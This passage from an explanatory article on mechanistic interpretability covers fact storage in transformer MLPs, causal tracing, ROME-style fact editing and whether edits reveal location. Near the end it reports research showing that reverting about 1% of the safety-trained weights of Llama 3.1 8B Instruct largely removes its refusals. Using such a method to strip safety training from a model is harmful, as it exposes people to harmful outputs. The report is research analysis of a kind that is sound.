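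where $f$ is the nonlinear function. The key $k_i$ determines which inputs activate neuron $i$, and the value $v_i$ is what the neuron then adds to the stream. Geva and colleagues found that keys match patterns in the training text, mostly shallow ones in lower layers and more semantic ones in upper layers. The values tend to favour the tokens likely to follow those patterns, especially in the upper layers.

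A researcher can read a neuron's value $v_i$ by multiplying it by $W_U$, the matrix that turns the final stream into logits. The product $W_U v_i$ has one number per vocabulary token, which measures how strongly the neuron directly promotes that token. This projection is the output counterpart of a de-embedding. Dar and colleagues later applied this kind of projection to a model's parameters more generally.

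One could look for a neuron whose key responds to "Michael Jordan" and whose value promotes "basketball". LM-Debugger, a 2022 tool, makes part of this search easy by indexing the top tokens of every value vector, so that a user can look up "basketball" without running the model. *KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) extends this tool with methods for editing facts. It also lets the user test an interpretation of a value vector by switching off one of the ten most active vectors on a prompt, or by raising its activation to the highest in its layer.

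Meng and colleagues, who developed a well-known method for editing facts, instead treat the whole list of neuron activations as one key and the layer's output as its value. On this view, a fact depends on the entire matrix, so it would be a mistake to look for a single neuron that stores it. Benz and colleagues note that the two views coincide for sparse units such as transcoder features.

Recent evidence suggests that neurons are at least reasonable units to read. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that the feed-forward layer's own memories are nearly as interpretable as dictionary features, although *Zoom In* had raised the worry that many neurons have no single meaning. This doesn't establish that a neuron whose value promotes "basketball" stores a fact about basketball, because a neuron can be easy to label and still have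 little effect on the answer.

The vocabulary projection can also be hard to interpret. Benz and colleagues applied it to the residual stream of GPT-2 XL and found that, on two prompts about the Space Needle, "Seattle" was among the top ten tokens by layer 3 or earlier. When the model completed "Elon Musk was born in", nothing associated with South Africa reached the top ten until layer 39. These are only a few examples, but they show that the depth at which an answer becomes readable can vary greatly between facts. A low rank in an early layer also doesn't mean the information is missing, since later layers may transform it before it resembles any output token.

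### Why a strong weight may not be a fact

Suppose a researcher finds a strong weight from a feature for Jordan's name to the word "baseball". Jordan played minor-league baseball, so the weight might reflect a real memory. But it connects a subject to an answer without specifying the relation between them. A model could have the same weight if it had learned that Jordan played baseball, that he watched it, or just that many articles mention both. In the basketball graph, the relation comes from the other route, which starts at "plays" and "sport".

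Indirect paths can also override a direct weight. If the name activates other features that suppress "baseball" and promote "basketball", the model may answer "basketball" despite the strong direct weight. The weight may also be pure interference, like the one from "IN" to "utions".

Conversely, a model can state a fact without a strong direct weight for it. Jordan's name could activate a Chicago Bulls feature, which activates a basketball feature, which promotes the answer "basketball", even if the direct weight from the name to "basketball" is zero. A table of direct weights would leave out this fact and, in the previous example, include an answer the model never gives.

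A researcher has to run the model to test whether a weight stores a fact. If a weight stores the fact that Jordan played baseball, removing the weight should make the model worse at answering questions about that fact, but not questions about other baseball players. This result would show only that the weight helps the model recall the fact, which could also be stored elsewhere.

### Where tracing finds a fact and where editing works

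The usual way to locate a fact is causal tracing. A researcher runs a prompt such as one asking for the Space Needle's city, then runs it again with random noise added to the embeddings of "Space Needle". They copy activations from the clean run into the noisy run, usually for several neighbouring layers at once, and see how much of the answer's probability returns:

$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}.$$

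In one example, "Seattle" had a probability of 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the noisy run. If copying one set of activations from the clean run raised the noisy run's probability to 0.462, the tracing effect would be 0.5.

Meng and colleagues used averaged tracing results to choose which layer their editing method, ROME, should change. ROME picks a key $k_*$ that represents the subject and a value $v_*$ that leads to the new answer. It then replaces the second matrix of an MLP layer, $W$, with

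$$\hat W = W + (v_* - Wk_*)\,\frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*},$$

where $C$ summarises the keys that ordinary text produces. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$, so the edited layer now returns the new value for that subject. This algebra works in any layer, whether or not the old fact was there.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether edits work best at the layers where tracing locates a fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, already completed correctly, and edited each one at various layers. They scored each edit by how much the new answer's probability rose, as a share of the largest possible rise. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in this score, and adding the tracing effect raised that to only 94.8%. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, facts with larger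 tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

One reason for caution is that ROME averaged above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tested other editing methods and tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and making the model state them from a noisy prompt. Across all these conditions, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

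Tracing measures where the activations carry information about an answer, not where changing the weights can override that answer. Hase and colleagues don't conclude that tracing is wrong. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, but only some happen to do so.

### What later work has added

Causal tracing remains a standard way to choose where to edit, according to *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026), and some newer results seem to support this use. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that learn to fill in masked words using the text on both sides. Tracing and editing both pointed to the early-to-middle MLP layers at the last token of the subject. The same region emerged in comparable models that predict one token at a time.

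This doesn't necessarily contradict Hase and colleagues. Suppose tracing effects and edit success both peak around layer 6 on average. A fact that traces to layer 18 may still be easiest to edit at layer 6. Tracing can then identify a good region for edits in general without helping to choose a layer for a particular fact.

Tracing may not even give a fact one location. Benz and colleagues traced the Eiffel Tower's location in GPT-2 XL with three wordings:

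| Prompt | Layer with the strongest effect |
|---|---|
| "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" | 12 |
| "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of" | 16 |
| "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in" | 20 |

Tracing two wordings of a prompt about the Space Needle found the largest effect at layer 14 for one and layer 18 for the other. These few examples can't show how often a change in wording changes the layer. Several layers may also have had similar effects, in which case a small change could reverse their order. But someone who traced only one wording would have no reason to doubt the layer they found.

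A successful edit doesn't show where a behavior is located in a model either. Wang and Veitch (2025) show this for truthfulness in Alpaca-7B in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* Earlier work had used probes to choose 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, and editing those heads made its answers more truthful. With the original editing method, the chosen heads clearly did better than random ones. Wang and Veitch then trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. The best edits at random heads were often as good as those at the chosen heads, and about as good as retraining all the heads' output weights. They also tested 24 heads one at a time and found five that worked equally well alone, none of which had scored highly on the probes.

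A single fact might be easier to locate than truthfulness, which is a broad tendency, but the same argument about evidence applies. If an edit at the supposed location works, the researcher also needs to know whether an equally good edit would work somewhere else. Comparing it with edits at random locations is too weak a test if the editing method suits the chosen location better.

Edits can also leave the original fact in the model. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) used ROME and a related method, MEMIT, to change facts in three models, for example making the model complete "Marie Curie discovered" with "krypton" instead of "radium". They then used thousands of edits at once to train a single mask that sets some of the edited layer's weights to zero. On edits not used in training, the models preferred the original answer in 68% to 82% of cases with the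 mask, compared with at most 7% without it. The mask removed 4.5% to 15.3% of the layer's weights.

This is unusually direct evidence that a model can encode a fact without retrieving it. The test facts came from the same ten relations as the training facts, so the mask might have learned to favour typical answers, but it couldn't have learned what Marie Curie discovered unless it was trained on an edit about her. The result doesn't show where the original fact is stored, because ROME adds its change to the old matrix and leaves the other layers unchanged. The fact could have survived in the edited layer, other layers, or both.

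Holmov and colleagues argue that the edit works by making later heads attend too much to an amplified signal. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer contributed about 35 times as much to the new answer's logit as the same layer contributed to the old answer's logit before the edit. Contributions from later attention layers also rose sharply. But a head that gives the same share of attention to a stronger signal also contributes more, so larger contributions alone don't show that attention moved. Blocking the masked weights during editing reduced ROME's success from 98% to 38%, so the edits evidently depend heavily on those weights but don't always need them.

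### Looking up a fact and reporting it

Some of the disagreement about where facts are stored may arise because different methods detect different stages of recall. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) distinguishes components that look up a fact, adding a subject's attributes to the stream, from components that later extract the answer. In the Jordan example, lookup would add basketball to the information at his surname, and extraction would move it to the final token when the prompt asks for a sport. The paper reports that causal tracing and attribution patching select a larger share of the extraction weights than of the lookup weights, because extraction has a larger direct effect on the output. It argues that edits to the extraction weights are less robust. If an edit blocks only one way of extracting a fact, another prompt may still elicit it.

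Attribution graphs may have the same bias. *SCAN* (2026) used them to choose what to edit for 1,000 facts in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 8B. About half of the important nodes were at the last token, and they were concentrated in early and middle-to-late layers. Tracing often highlights the last token of the subject instead. Because an attribution graph is built backward from the output, it includes components that help output an answer as well as any that retrieve it. *SCAN* did better than other methods on nearly all measures after 1,000 successive edits, which is a good reason to use it for editing. But Wang and Veitch's experiment shows that successful editing isn't evidence that the selected nodes store the facts.

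To show convincingly where a fact is stored, researchers need a model in which they can rule out other locations. *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) comes close with a model that has a separate, addressable memory. For each fact, one memory unit received 93% to 98% of the weight when the model read from memory, and changing other units did not affect recall. The researchers also checked whether the model used the same unit when the fact was the second step of a two-step question. They don't rule out that other parameters hold related information. An ordinary transformer has no such memory units, so a claim about where it stores a fact would be much harder to support with these tests.

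### Fixed weights and changing selections

In *Circuit Fingerprints*, Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026) make the much broader claim that circuits are "stable structures encoded in the model's weights", which the model activates whenever a task requires them. On this view, the same components recall a capital whether the question is about France or Germany. Saurez and colleagues cite earlier work to support this view, then test the related hypothesis that running an answer token through the model by itself reveals the components that would produce it.

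To compare "Paris" with "Rome", they run each word alone and take the difference between the two final streams, $\Delta r$. They also run two prompts with those answers and record the change in each component's output, $\Delta o_c$. If $W_c$ is the matrix through which component $c$ writes to the stream, its direct score is

$$S_c = \Delta o_c \cdot \frac{W_c^{\top}\Delta r}{\lVert\Delta r\rVert}.$$

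A component scores highly if its output changes in the direction that separates the answers. The full method also scores connections between components, using only the final token position. Saurez and colleagues tested it on the Mary-and-John sentences, subject–verb agreement and multiple-choice questions, in models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. The method's circuits were usually almost as faithful as those from gradient methods. For example, in GPT-2 Small on the Mary-and-John sentences, their average distance from the full model's performance was 0.06, compared with 0.03 for EAP-IG.

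These results support the hypothesis about answer tokens, but not the claim of stability. The scores come from activations on pairs of prompts, and the tests measure task performance without comparing the circuits for separate prompts. The reported circuit tests also don't cover capitals. Franco and colleagues did compare single prompts and found that GPT-2 Small's circuits split by the order of the names. The narrower claim that replacing "Mary and John" with "Alice and Bob" makes no difference could still be true. But the weights stay fixed whether or not it is, so we can't infer from their stability that the model uses the same components each time.

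A circuit can even consist entirely of weights and still depend on prompts. Arora and colleagues applied Matryoshka attribution to the difference between two versions of a model, one before and one after the training that taught it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. If $\theta_b$ and $\theta_s$ are the two sets of weights, they run a mixture

$$\theta^* = \theta_b + \alpha \odot (\theta_s - \theta_b),$$

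where $\alpha$ contains a number between 0 and 1 for each group of weights. The method generates answers to a set of harmful prompts, has another model score them, and uses reinforcement learning to rank the groups by how much they affect refusal.

In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, returning the top 1% of weights to their earlier values removed most refusals. The score for harmful answers rose from 2.6 to 84.0 on prompts of the kind used in training and from 27.1 to 99.3 on a separate test, so the selection works beyond the prompts that produced it. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell only from 81.0% to 79.5%. The weights were selected for one behaviour, though, and prompts about geography could produce a different ranking. The experiment also doesn't rule out that a different 1% would work as well.

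Arora and colleagues compute scores over a whole dataset and leave scores for individual examples to future work. Those scores would vary between prompts, because a weight's contribution depends on the activation it multiplies. A weight that helps connect Jordan with basketball is present on every prompt, but it belongs in the explanation of an answer only when its input is active.
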